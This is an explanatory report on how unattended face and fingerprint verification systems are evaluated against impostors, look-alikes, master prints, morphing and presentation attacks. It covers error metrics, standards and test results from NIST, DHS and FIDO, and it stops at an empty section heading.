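# Evidence for trusting automated biometric verification under attack

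## How an unattended biometric check decides and where it can be attacked

Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that a person matches the identity they claim. For example, a traveller at an automatic border gate claims to be the holder of the passport they present, and someone opening a bank account from home claims to be the person on a driving licence. Software compares a new biometric sample, the *probe*, with a stored or printed one, the *reference*, and accepts or refuses the claim. The sample can be a face, fingerprint, iris or voice, though most of the public evidence about attacks concerns faces.

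A biometric check is *unattended* when no human operator watches the capture or reviews the decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) distinguish two unattended settings for identity proofing, the process of establishing who a new applicant is. In the on-site setting, the applicant uses a kiosk or workstation that the service controls. In the remote setting, the applicant uses their own phone or laptop and the service controls neither the place nor the device, so all the information it receives comes through equipment that a dishonest applicant may own.

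### One face check, from camera to decision

In remote verification, an applicant may photograph a licence and then take a selfie. In the workflow that NIST gives as a common example, the service first collects the document and some personal details, then checks that the document is authentic and valid, and finally checks whether the applicant is its rightful owner. The face comparison is used only for that last check, so it can't correct an earlier mistake. If the licence is forged, a perfect match shows only that the applicant looks like the person in its photo.

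The reference image comes from the identity document. It can be a photo that the applicant takes of the document or a digital face image that the phone reads electronically, for instance from a chip. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, requires laboratories to test the two separately because differences in image quality may change the results (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2025).

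The probe is the selfie. If the picture is too dark, the software may ask the applicant to move and try again. Under FIDO's rules, each try is a *verification attempt*, and the whole sequence up to "accept" or "reject" is a *verification transaction*, which should take no more than 30 seconds. Sometimes the system gets no usable image, which testers record as a failure to acquire.

An attack detector, which is a separate classifier with its own errors, checks the images for signs of a printed photo, a screen or a mask. The system may reject an attempt based on the detector's output alone, or it may combine that output with the result of the comparison. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Marcel, 2025) describes a scheme that fuses the two scores into one number with one threshold.

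The comparison itself does not work on pixels. A neural network turns each face image into an *embedding*, a list of typically several hundred numbers. No single number in the list need mean anything ("distance between the eyes", say). Developers train the network on many pictures of many people until pictures of one person give lists that point in nearly the same direction, and pictures of different people give lists that point in different ones. The system then needs a measure of how closely two lists agree in direction, and a common choice is cosine similarity. For a reference embedding $r$ and a probe embedding $p$, each with $n$ numbers, it is

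$$s(r,p)=\frac{r\cdot p}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Three numbers are enough for an example. Let the licence photo give $r=(2,1,2)$, which has length $\sqrt{4+1+4}=3$. The real owner's selfie gives $p=(2,2,1)$, also of length 3. The products sum to $4+2+2=8$, so the score is $8/9$, about 0.89. A stranger's selfie gives $q=(1,-2,2)$, again of length 3, and here the sum is $2-2+4=4$ and the score $4/9$, about 0.44. If the system accepts every score above a *threshold* of 0.6, the owner gets in and the stranger doesn't. (A score of 0.89 is not an 89% chance that the two faces belong to one person. It is a measure of an angle, and turning it into a probability takes further data and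 further assumptions.)

### Two errors and one threshold

A licence's owner may score low because they have aged since the photo was taken, and a stranger may score high because they resemble the owner. Two rates describe these mistakes in individual comparisons. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that do not score above it.

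Suppose a tester has ten same-person scores, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.68, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.90, and ten different-person scores, 0.02, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.58. (These are invented, and a real test needs far more of both.) Moving the threshold then has this effect:

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
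| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Because the scores for owners and strangers overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. A better network reduces the overlap, whereas changing the threshold only shifts errors between owners the system turns away and owners whose accounts it opens to strangers.

Users meet transactions, not single comparisons, and for these the terms are *false accept rate* (FAR) and *false reject rate* (FRR). FIDO Alliance defines them for its tests as

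$$\text{FAR}=\frac{\text{accepted zero-effort impostor transactions}}{\text{all zero-effort impostor transactions}}$$

$$\text{FRR}=\frac{\text{same-person transactions that end in a reject, or in which every attempt fails to acquire}}{\text{all same-person transactions}}$$

When a transaction allows retries, its FAR can differ from the FMR of a single comparison. With an FMR of 0.1% and three attempts per transaction, independent attempts would give an FAR of $1-0.999^3$, about 0.3%. But attempts are not independent, because a stranger who resembles the owner on the first try still resembles them on the third, and a poor licence photo spoils every retry by the real owner. A tester therefore has to measure the transaction rather than calculate one rate from the other. The literature doesn't use the two terms consistently. Marcel's slides, for instance, treat FMR and FAR as names for the same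 thing, so a reader comparing published figures has to check whether each one counts comparisons or transactions.

FIDO's rules also require the vendor to fix one threshold before testing and use it for both rates. Otherwise a vendor could measure security at a strict threshold and convenience at a lax one.

### Nine points of attack, four classes of attack

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 contains a diagram of a generic biometric system with nine places where an attacker could interfere. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, reproduces it with these labels:

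| Part of the system | Attack point in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Data capture (camera, fingerprint sensor) | Presentation attack |
| Path from capture to signal processing | Biometric data injection attack |
| Signal processing, which extracts the features | Override signal processor |
| Path from signal processing to the comparator | Modify probe |
| Comparator | Override comparator |
| Path from the comparator to the decision | Modify score |
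| Decision | Override decision |
| Data storage | Override or modify database |
| Path from storage to the comparator | Modify biometric reference |

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) acknowledges that an attacker, who may be an insider, can subvert the system at any point, but its series covers only attacks at the capture device. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, and the international standard that is to follow it cover only injection attacks. The other seven of the nine attack points fall outside all of these standards.

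Some of those seven are less alarming than they sound because the defence is ordinary computer security: access control, signed software and logs. For example, these measures protect the decision module from an attacker who could otherwise write "accept" into it without presenting a face. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) lists three main points for a targeted attack on a biometric system: the capture device, data transmission and data storage.

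For the purpose of collecting evidence it helps to sort attacks by what the attacker exploits, which gives four classes.

Some attackers exploit the matcher or the stored reference while the system works as designed. They find a look-alike whose face the system confuses with the target's, or they tamper with the reference. This group also includes morphing, in which someone enrols with a picture manipulated to match two or more people. The ISO/IEC 30107 series does not cover morphing.

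Some attackers show the sensor a printed or on-screen image, a silicone mask, or make-up that imitates the target. The standards call this a *presentation attack*. Marcel considers these attacks a major threat because they require no knowledge of the system's inner workings.

In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's data with other data, such as a prepared video, before the system extracts any features. According to the draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), this requires partial control of the device, so most such attacks happen on unsupervised devices.

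The remaining class is the *adversarial perturbation*, a change to the input that an attacker computes to make the neural network give a chosen wrong output. It has no box in the diagram. An attacker can present it to the camera on a printed object or insert it after the camera in a digital file. It is a separate class because it exploits a weakness in the mathematics of the network and requires different testing methods.

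### Why accuracy is not security evidence

The false accept rate (FAR) that vendors quote, such as one in many thousands, measures how often a system accepts a *zero-effort impostor*, someone who claims another person's identity but presents their own unaltered face. Laboratories estimate it without anyone posing as an impostor, by comparing the transactions that honest volunteers recorded with other volunteers' references. A note in FIDO Alliance's requirements explains that the FAR gives no information on how a system behaves under a dedicated attack. The vocabulary standard that the requirements cite for comparisons between different people also warns that these "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors".

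Face matchers that are better at telling strangers apart may also be easier to fool. Marcel presents figures from a 2017 study by Mohammadi and colleagues, who showed presentation attacks to five face matchers and counted how many scored above the threshold. Three systems built on deep neural networks matched 97.0%, 99.8% and 99.9% of the attacks to the target, compared with 94.4% for ISV, an older statistical method, and 87.8% for the product ROC-SDK. Marcel concludes that better recognition brings greater vulnerability. Five systems are too few to establish a general rule, and these matchers ran without an attack detector, but the mechanism is plausible. A good matcher recognises its owner in bad light, at an odd angle and through a cheap camera, so it is also likely to accept a photo of the owner, which is another degraded view of the same face.

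Raising the match threshold is a poor remedy because it rejects genuine users as well as photographs of them. Adding an attack detector is far more effective. In another comparison in Marcel's slides, four face matchers accepted between 88.5% and 95% of attacks on their own, but only about 2.6% to 5.7% when their scores were combined with a detector's. These figures apply only to the attacks in that test.

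FIDO's certification limits are much looser for deliberate attacks than for accidental matches, which are measured by the false accept rate (FAR). At the stricter of its two levels for remote face verification, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the FAR must be below 1 in 3,000. The same certificate allows up to 7% of impersonation attacks by any one method to succeed, which is about 210 times the FAR limit.

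### What changes when nobody is watching

In 2019, primary school children in China showed that a photograph of the owner's face could open lockers secured by face recognition. Marcel uses this as an example of a presentation attack, but it equally illustrates the lack of supervision. Any attendant would have noticed a child holding a picture up to the camera, but the software could detect only the irregularities its makers had designed it to detect.

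People can be fooled too. In another of Marcel's cases, a young man boarded a plane in Hong Kong wearing a silicone mask of an old man, though staff had presumably looked at him. An attendant adds a second kind of judgement, which doesn't always fail in the same cases as the machine, and some risk that the attacker will be caught. According to the ballot text for the injection standard, supervision may make the attack more difficult.

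A bank clerk who misjudges a face makes one mistake, but a weakness in a matching network is present in every copy until somebody finds it and releases a fix. Scale also affects honest users, since a service with an FRR of 5% and a million honest transactions a year rejects 50,000 of them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the volume on authentication, advise services to compare biometrics on the user's own device where they can, because a central verifier offers more scope for large-scale attacks.

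Attackers can also make repeated attempts, which would be hard at a staffed counter but is easy with software unless someone sets a limit. Under NIST's rules, a biometric login may allow five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if it has attack detection that meets the requirements, before it must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. It must disable biometrics after 50 failures, or 100 with such detection. NIST also recommends that fewer than 7% of impersonation attacks succeed in tests. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1-0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. This illustrates how the risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the per-attempt rate, but it is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent (a mask that has failed nine times will probably fail the tenth).

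Limits on attempts per account also don't stop an attacker who spreads attempts across many accounts. At an FAR of 1 in 3,000, a person who tries their own face once against each of 3,000 accounts has about a 63% chance of opening at least one, again assuming the attempts are independent, and no account records more than one failure.

### A claim, an argument and evidence

"The system is 99.9% accurate" therefore doesn't describe how well the system resists attack. Safety and security engineers use an *assurance case* for this, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. For a face check, the claim might be: "Version 4 of this software, at this threshold and on these phones, lets through at most 2% of impersonation attempts by attackers with a week to prepare and $5,000 to spend." This claim specifies the system, the setting and the attacker,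 and evidence could show it to be false.

The evidence might be a laboratory test. The FIDO Alliance requires one with 15 subjects and 14 *attack species*, meaning classes of attack object that share a method of production. The argument then has to include reasons to expect that those 14 species resemble what criminals will use next year, and that the result holds for phones the laboratory didn't use and for a network the vendor has retrained since. It also has to cover attacks that bypass the camera. If the argument doesn't cover one of these points, the claim has to be narrowed to what the argument supports, perhaps to "at most 2% of attacks with printed photos and screens".

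Different parts of the case also need different sorts of evidence. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* quotes a description of how two professions approach testing. Biometrics specialists run large statistical evaluations to measure how likely an attack is to work, while IT security specialists ask "did I get in or not?" A rate suits attacks that work only sometimes, like a mask under changing light. The yes-or-no question is better for a hole in the software, since an attack that gets through once may well get through every time. A laboratory that finds no hole in two weeks has learned only that its own staff could not find one in that time.

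## Impostors who exploit the matcher or the stored reference

A woman who borrows her sister's driving licence and takes a selfie shows the camera a real, live, unaltered face. The attack detector has nothing to find and nobody has touched the data path, so the check depends entirely on whether the matcher can tell the sisters apart. She counts as a zero-effort impostor, so the false match rate (FMR) covers her in principle. But a published FMR is an average over many pairs of people, and a fraudster, who can choose whose identity to claim, would never choose most of those pairs.

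Suppose that one pair in 1,000 in a test consists of close relatives, and that the software wrongly matches half of those pairs and no others. The tester will correctly report a false match rate of 1 in 2,000, but a woman using her sister's licence will have an even chance of getting in.

### Twins and siblings

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, quotes Apple's support page for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. Apple claims a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 but warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

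The problem persists at very strict settings. In *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, Grother (2025) shows that two commercial matchers, from Idemia and Paravision, both matched a pair of twins, and also matched a NIST colleague of his with her sister. The scores were so high that fewer than 1 in 2 million ordinary different-person comparisons would reach them, so a service would have needed an even stricter threshold to tell the sisters apart. Two pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an FMR of one in a million offers no protection against some relatives.

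According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, with a little over half of the fraternal pairs being of the same sex. A service with 10 million American customers would therefore have about 70,000 with an identical twin. Each twin can impersonate only one person, which limits the damage. A service that needs to prevent even that could use another biometric, such as the iris. In images from a twins' festival, iris comparisons between identical twins showed no sign of scoring higher than comparisons between unrelated people.

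### Groups in which strangers match more often

Strangers can have good odds too, depending on who they are. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page for this part of the institute's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, covers comparisons between high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST fixes one threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000, and then counts false matches group by group. Grother marks three results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics:

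| Both people are | FMR | Multiple of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 2 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 167 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 463 |

Even the Polish men exceed the overall rate, probably because pairing people of the same sex, age and country removes the pairs that are easy to tell apart. In another of Grother's charts, for men aged 20 to 35, many pairings of men from different parts of the world have a false match rate near one in a million. A test that pairs volunteers at random includes many such comparisons, so it makes the system look safer than it is against an impostor who picks a victim similar to themselves. NIST therefore advises testers to use pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

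That is one algorithm, and products differ a lot. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which draws on NIST's data, reports that false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst group than for the best. It also reports that absolute differences between groups are often below 1%, and that many algorithms are 98–99% accurate in every group. But that accuracy figure measures how often people match themselves, so it concerns honest users. For false matches, small absolute differences matter a great deal. Rates of 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 72 differ by only 1.4 percentage points, but the first means 6 wrongly opened accounts per 100,000 attempts and the second means nearly 1,400.

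Better photography won't remove the differences in false match rates (FMR) between groups. According to NIST, false matches come mainly from faces that really are similar, and they occur even in pristine images. Bad lighting and badly aimed cameras cause false non-matches instead. An algorithm may also give systematically higher scores to one group than to another, and NIST lists too few training images of the higher-scoring group as a possible cause. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have a low FMR on Chinese faces, which is consistent with this explanation. He advises operators to find out who matches whom in their own system, raise the threshold where false matches are too common, and avoid algorithms whose rates vary widely between groups.

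### Random and similar impostors in the same test

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products against both kinds of impostor. Track 1 of its Remote Identity Validation Rally, held at the Maryland Test Facility, tested how well 16 systems could determine whether a selfie showed the person on a genuine US state-issued ID. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part and that the test used three phone models (iPhone 14, Google Pixel 7 and Samsung Galaxy S22).

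DHS set two levels for each measure, a "threshold" for acceptable performance and a stricter "goal" for mature products. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a press release from one of the participants, lists them:

| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| System can't process the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| System can't process the ID image | 5% | 1% |
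| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate (FMR) | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal. Many of the failures affected honest users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* describes systems that failed at the first step, cropping the face out of the ID image, and three vendors that refused more than half of genuine users. The scoring was also strict. For processing failures and the FNMR, each system was scored on its worst combination of state ID and phone. One combination, Maryland licences with the Pixel 7, had 298 test cases, so a system could fail to process two licences and still meet the 1% goal, but a third failure would miss it. Fourteen failures would still meet the 5% threshold, so a decent product could easily meet the threshold and miss the goal.

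The impostor results are more relevant to security. DHS first compared people at random, then counted false matches only between people of similar age, sex and race. For the median system, the false match rate was about 11 times higher for the similar pairs. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate for these pairs, according to Biometric Update, and only three stayed under 0.01%. Of those three, only Paravision's also met all the other goals.

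Four of the five systems that met every standard goal missed the same FMR goal when the impostors resembled their victims. Shufti, one of the four, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar-looking people, a rate of 0.02%, and presents this as "strong impostor resistance". That rate is twice the goal. According to Paravision, none of the five made more than 146 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons of random pairs, or about 0.002%. Both rates are small, but only the rate for similar-looking people is very relevant to fraud.

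Real fraudsters may do better than the similar impostors did. Those pairs shared only an age bracket, a sex and a race, and were not chosen for resemblance, despite the "look-alike" in Paravision's title. If a system has an FMR of exactly 1 in 10,000 on random pairs and 11 times that on similar ones, a thief with 500 stolen licences of people like himself has about a 42% chance that at least one would match his face, assuming the comparisons are independent. He can also discard the licences least likely to match before he makes any attempt on the service.

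Even so, matching is the strongest part of remote verification. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that attack detection in the Rally's Track 3 did far worse than matching.

### Inputs that match many people

An impostor could also look for a face that matches many victims, rather than for a victim who resembles him. Researchers call such an input a *wolf*, a term that Doddington and colleagues introduced in 1998 for speakers whom voice recognition systems easily mistake for other people.

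Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, turned the idea into a security measure. Take one input and compare it with every user's reference, and note the share of users it matches. Then do the same for every other input the system could conceivably receive. The highest share is the *wolf attack probability* (WAP). With $N$ users, $r_u$ for the reference of user $u$, $w$ for an input, $s$ for the comparison score and $\tau$ for the threshold,

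$$\text{WAP}=\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\Pr\big[s(r_u,w)>\tau\big]$$

The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the largest share of users that any single input matches, and the false match rate (FMR) is the average of that share over all inputs, so the WAP is at least as high as the FMR. It may be far higher. If a system has an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and some input matches 2% of its users, that input is 200 times as likely as a random stranger's face to match a randomly chosen user. Someone who tries it once on each of 100 randomly chosen accounts has a probability of $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of opening at least one, compared with about 1% for a stranger who tries his own face.

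The demographic figures show that an ordinary person can be a wolf. An average Nigerian woman over 65 matches 1 in 72 (1.4%) of the other women in her group.

A tester can estimate an FMR from a sample of people, but the WAP depends on every possible input, and no sample covers them all. Finding a wolf shows that the WAP is at least as high as that wolf's match rate, but a failed search sets no upper limit.

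The best-known wolves are fingerprints. A phone's sensor is smaller than a fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if any of them matches. With 12 stored prints and an FMR of 0.1% per comparison, a random finger would have about a 1.2% chance of unlocking the phone. In *MasterPrint*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2017) searched for partial prints that match unusually many others. In random batches of 800 partial prints, on average 92 each matched at least 4% of the rest of the batch, compared with one among 800 full prints. With five attempts per account, their selected or synthetic prints matched between 26% and 65% of users, depending on how many partial prints each account held.

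Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMasterPrints*, trained a generative network on real prints and then searched its output for complete fingerprint images that matched as many people as possible. On prints from a phone-type sensor, a single image matched about three quarters of the people at a threshold with an FMR of 1%, more than a fifth at 0.1%, and about 1% at 0.01%, so a strict threshold helps a lot. Both teams used stored data, not fake fingers on real phones. They also counted a user as matched if any one of several stored prints matched, which explains part of the excess over the nominal FMR.

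The evidence is weaker for faces. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) used the same kind of search with a generator of realistic portraits. Fewer than ten generated faces together matched over 40% of the people in the test set, for each of three face recognition networks. The faces look like ordinary portraits to a person, unlike many inputs that carry a computed perturbation.

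In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks and Its Relation to the Capacity of Face Representations* (2022), Terhörst and colleagues objected that the earlier work had used older networks and small test sets, and had rarely tested a master face on a network other than the one used to find it. With six newer networks and much larger datasets, they found that master faces made with one network did about as well on another as an ordinary impostor's face. They also argued geometrically that if a network keeps identities well apart, a single embedding can be close to only a limited number of them. These results are reassuring for a service whose matcher attackers can't obtain, but less so for one that uses a public network or ships its matcher inside an app.

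Some inputs raise the FMR without any search by the attacker. Grother shows that images of two different people can score high when one image is only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches increase as the head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping anomalous inputs out of the network. A quality check before the comparison is therefore a security control as well as a convenience, and a tester should measure the FMR without it.

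### Attacks on the reference

A perfect matcher would reject every look-alike and every wolf, but it would still accept anyone who matched the stored reference, even if that reference came from a forged licence. Track 1 of the Rally could not test this because it used only genuine documents. Track 2 tested whether systems recognise false documents, and Biometric Update calls its results "soberingly poor".

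References can also leak. Grother reports that attackers with machine-learning expertise and a supply of face images paired with their embeddings can turn stored embeddings back into face images. Such an attacker who steals a reference database may be able to recover a usable picture of everyone in it.

Governments digitally sign the photo in an electronic passport so that any change after issue can be detected. A border gate can't determine from the signature where the photo came from. In some countries the applicant supplies the photo, which makes *morphing* possible.

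Grother describes a scheme in which an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport using a printed morph, a single image made from photos of himself and the attacker. A clerk approves the picture because it looks like the applicant. The resulting passport is genuine, with a valid signature, and both men can travel on it. In Grother's example, an Idemia matcher compared a morph with each of the two people in it, and both comparisons produced scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million ordinary comparisons between different people reach.

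The geometry of embeddings shows why this works. Suppose that two people's embeddings are at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0, and that the morph's embedding lies exactly halfway between them (real morphs are less tidy). Its angle to each is 45 degrees, which gives a score of 0.71 with both, comfortably above the threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example. A threshold of 0.71 would stop it, and would also refuse five of the ten genuine users in that example. In general, if the two people score $c$ with each other, a halfway morph scores

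$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with each of them. Accomplices who resemble each other with a score of 0.4 would reach 0.84.

### Detecting morphs

An issuing office can look for traces of manipulation in the photo. Morphing software tends to leave flaws around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and patches of inconsistent skin. In NIST's tests of detectors that examine a single image, the one Grother shows has very low error rates on morphs from tools whose output its developers had trained on, but does poorly on morphs from unfamiliar tools. His 2026 slides still list this failure to generalise as the main challenge, and the number of tools keeps growing. Printing and scanning can also hide traces, which makes detection harder for a clerk who receives a paper print.

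A border gate also has a live image of the traveller's face. A *differential* detector compares it with the stored photo and looks for pairs that are similar enough to match but less similar than two photos of one person should be. Because it relies on identity rather than on the flaws left by one morphing tool, its results vary less between kinds of morph. The differential detector in Grother's 2025 slides found four in five morphs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 in 200 genuine photos. He calls that useful accuracy and considers morph detection ready for pilots.

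A false alarm rate of 1 in 200 is high for an unattended gate. If ten of 100,000 travellers had a morphed passport, the detector would catch eight and raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real, and somebody would have to investigate every one. The figure of ten is a guess, and Grother wants the pilots to answer, among other questions, how common morphs are.

The method also fails when accomplices look alike, because their morph is close to both of them, as the formula above suggests, and the difference it relies on disappears. An honest traveller who has aged since the photo was taken differs from it as they would from a morph, which sets off a false alarm. In remote verification, the second image is a selfie from the applicant's own phone, and that selfie may be fake.

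Grother prefers to prevent applicants from submitting a morph in the first place. Either trained staff take the photo in person, at first issue and at every renewal, or the applicant uses a tamper-proof booth with attack detection and a direct connection to the issuing authority. The reference then shows one living person who was present, so there is no need to rely on later morph detection. He also presents a trusted form of remote capture that avoids morphing and injection, but leaves open whether it prevents presentation attacks, so an authority that replaces mailed-in photos with an unsupervised camera still needs evidence that the camera can detect a mask.

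Live enrolment also takes years to have its full effect. Many countries issue adult passports for ten years, so travellers will keep presenting passports with photos submitted by post for a decade after the last office stops accepting such photos. A country that takes all its own passport photos live still has to admit travellers from countries that don't.

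## Testing attacks shown to the sensor

Passport offices with unsupervised cameras and banks that accept selfies need software that can tell an applicant from someone wearing a mask of the applicant. Vendors call this *liveness detection*. The standards use the broader term presentation attack detection (PAD), which fits better because an attacker wearing a mask is also alive.

### Passive and active checks

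A *passive* check analyses the captured images and requires no action from the user. It mostly looks for traces of the attack object. Paper is flat, so the shadows on a printed face don't shift as they would on a real one. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's own grid and produce faint stripes. Printers narrow the range of colours, and masks tend to lack pores and fit badly around the eyes. Developers usually train a neural network on genuine and fake pictures instead of programming each cue separately. The network may use any difference between the two sets, even an irrelevant one such as the lighting in the room where the masks were photographed.

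*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on images stored at NIST. Several algorithms detected printed photos and tablets almost perfectly when the images showed the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Error rates rose for every algorithm, and sharply for some, when the images were zoomed in to exclude the edges and hands. The near-perfect results had apparently depended partly on those cues.

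An *active* check asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and tests whether the response matches the request. In a head turn, the nose moves further across the image than the ears do, whereas a flat picture moves as one piece. Some systems light the face with changing colours and check the reflections. An attacker then has to imitate the response as well as the face. A printed photo can't do that, but a person wearing a mask can turn their head normally. Active checks also take longer, and honest users make mistakes in them.

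Extra hardware can help detect these attacks. Materials look different under near-infrared light than under visible light, and a time-of-flight sensor measures depth by timing reflected light. The owner of a border gate can install both, but a bank can't assume that a remote user's laptop has them.

### A test under ISO/IEC 30107-3

ISO/IEC 30107-3, revised in 2023, is the international standard for testing attack detectors. The laboratory begins by choosing attack *species*, each made by a single method. Ten silicone masks of ten people, all made the same way, belong to one species. Several such masks of the same person form a *series*. A laboratory that used only one series would learn little about whether the method works for other faces.

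The laboratory then recruits subjects to act as genuine users, and it may also copy their faces. The quality of the copies matters, because a poor mask makes any detector look good. Nobody has a reliable model of how skilled attackers are, so the standard's introduction suggests that testers assume the worst case, an attacker who always uses the best quality possible.

The threshold on the detector's score sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The same fixed threshold has to apply to both the attacks and the genuine users, as under FIDO's rules for matchers.

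Testers then run attack and genuine transactions on the system. Their skill affects the result, since a different tester, or the same tester after some practice, may get a mask accepted more often. According to ISO/IEC, any error rate above 0% for a species therefore proves only that the species can succeed. The laboratory reports the results for each species separately.

Some tests are small. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes how the laboratory BixeLab tested a product called TrueID with 100 attack transactions over four species and 40 genuine transactions by eight people. If the laboratory divided the attacks equally, it made 25 per species, and even zero successes in 25 tries are compatible with a true success rate of several per cent. One refused genuine transaction would have changed the false alarm rate by 2.5 percentage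 points. BixeLab's statement that it tested the product "in compliance with" the standard describes its method and gives no error rate.

The standard also doesn't define levels of attack or acceptable error rates, so laboratories set their own, according to Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*. iBeta, a widely used American laboratory, has three levels. By Paravision's account, iBeta passes a product only if no attack succeeds, but often allows it to refuse up to 15% of genuine presentations. iBeta publishes the pass but leaves vendors to disclose the refusals, and many don't.

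### Four error rates

The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly classes as genuine. It applies to one species at a time. For species $s$,

$$\text{APCER}_s=\frac{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ classed as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of species } s}$$

The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the detector's false alarm rate:

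$$\text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine presentations classed as attacks}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

An attack that gets past the detector still has to match the victim's reference. The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) counts only impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts, again for one species:

$$\text{IAPAR}_s=\frac{\text{impersonation attacks of species } s \text{ that the system accepts}}{\text{all impersonation attacks of species } s}$$

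The 2023 edition added the *relative impostor attack presentation accept rate* (RIAPAR), which combines IAPAR with the false reject rate (FRR) at the same threshold:

$$\text{RIAPAR}=\text{IAPAR}+\text{FRR}$$

ID R&D, a company that sells passive liveness software, gives a worked example with 1,000 impersonation attacks and 10,000 genuine samples. The detector lets four attacks through, an APCER of 0.4%, and the matcher accepts three of those four. The IAPAR is $3/1{,}000$, or 0.3%. The detector also refuses 420 genuine samples, a BPCER of 4.2%, and the matcher refuses five of the remaining 9,580. That makes 425 refusals in 10,000, an FRR of 4.25%. The RIAPAR is

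$$0.3\%+4.25\%=4.55\%$$

In this example, the attack detector caused 420 of the 425 refusals, so nearly all the inconvenience comes from it rather than from the matcher. ID R&D welcomes RIAPAR because a vendor can no longer report perfect security without revealing how many customers it turned away. But the sum gives equal weight to a successful fraud and a refused customer, so a buyer needs to see both rates. A system with an IAPAR of 4.25% and an FRR of 0.3% would also score 4.55%, but it would let in about 14 times as many attackers.

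The example also treats its 1,000 attacks as one group. If they came from ten species with 100 attacks each, and the three successes were all silicone masks, the IAPAR for silicone masks would be 3%.

An example in the ISO/IEC standard compares two systems, each attacked 100 times with each of ten species. The first detects every attack from nine species but none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of the attacks from each species. Attackers who learn about the tenth species can defeat the first system every time, so it is less secure despite its higher average, unless something else prevents that attack. The standard therefore also defines the APCER of the most successful species within a given *attack potential*, meaning a given level of knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. In this example it is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

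Real detectors also vary greatly between species. For each kind of impersonation attack, Ngan and colleagues report the algorithm that missed the fewest attacks when the threshold allowed a BPCER of 1%:

| Attack | Lowest APCER among 82 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet | 0% |
| Printed photo or tablet, zoomed in | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% |
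| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% |

NIST kept three of the attacks secret so that developers wouldn't tune their products to them, although all the methods were publicly known. No algorithm performed best in every test. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation, which suggests that the four relied on partly different cues. These results are from early 2023 and cover software that received stored pictures and had no control over the camera.

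### Eighteen systems in the Rally

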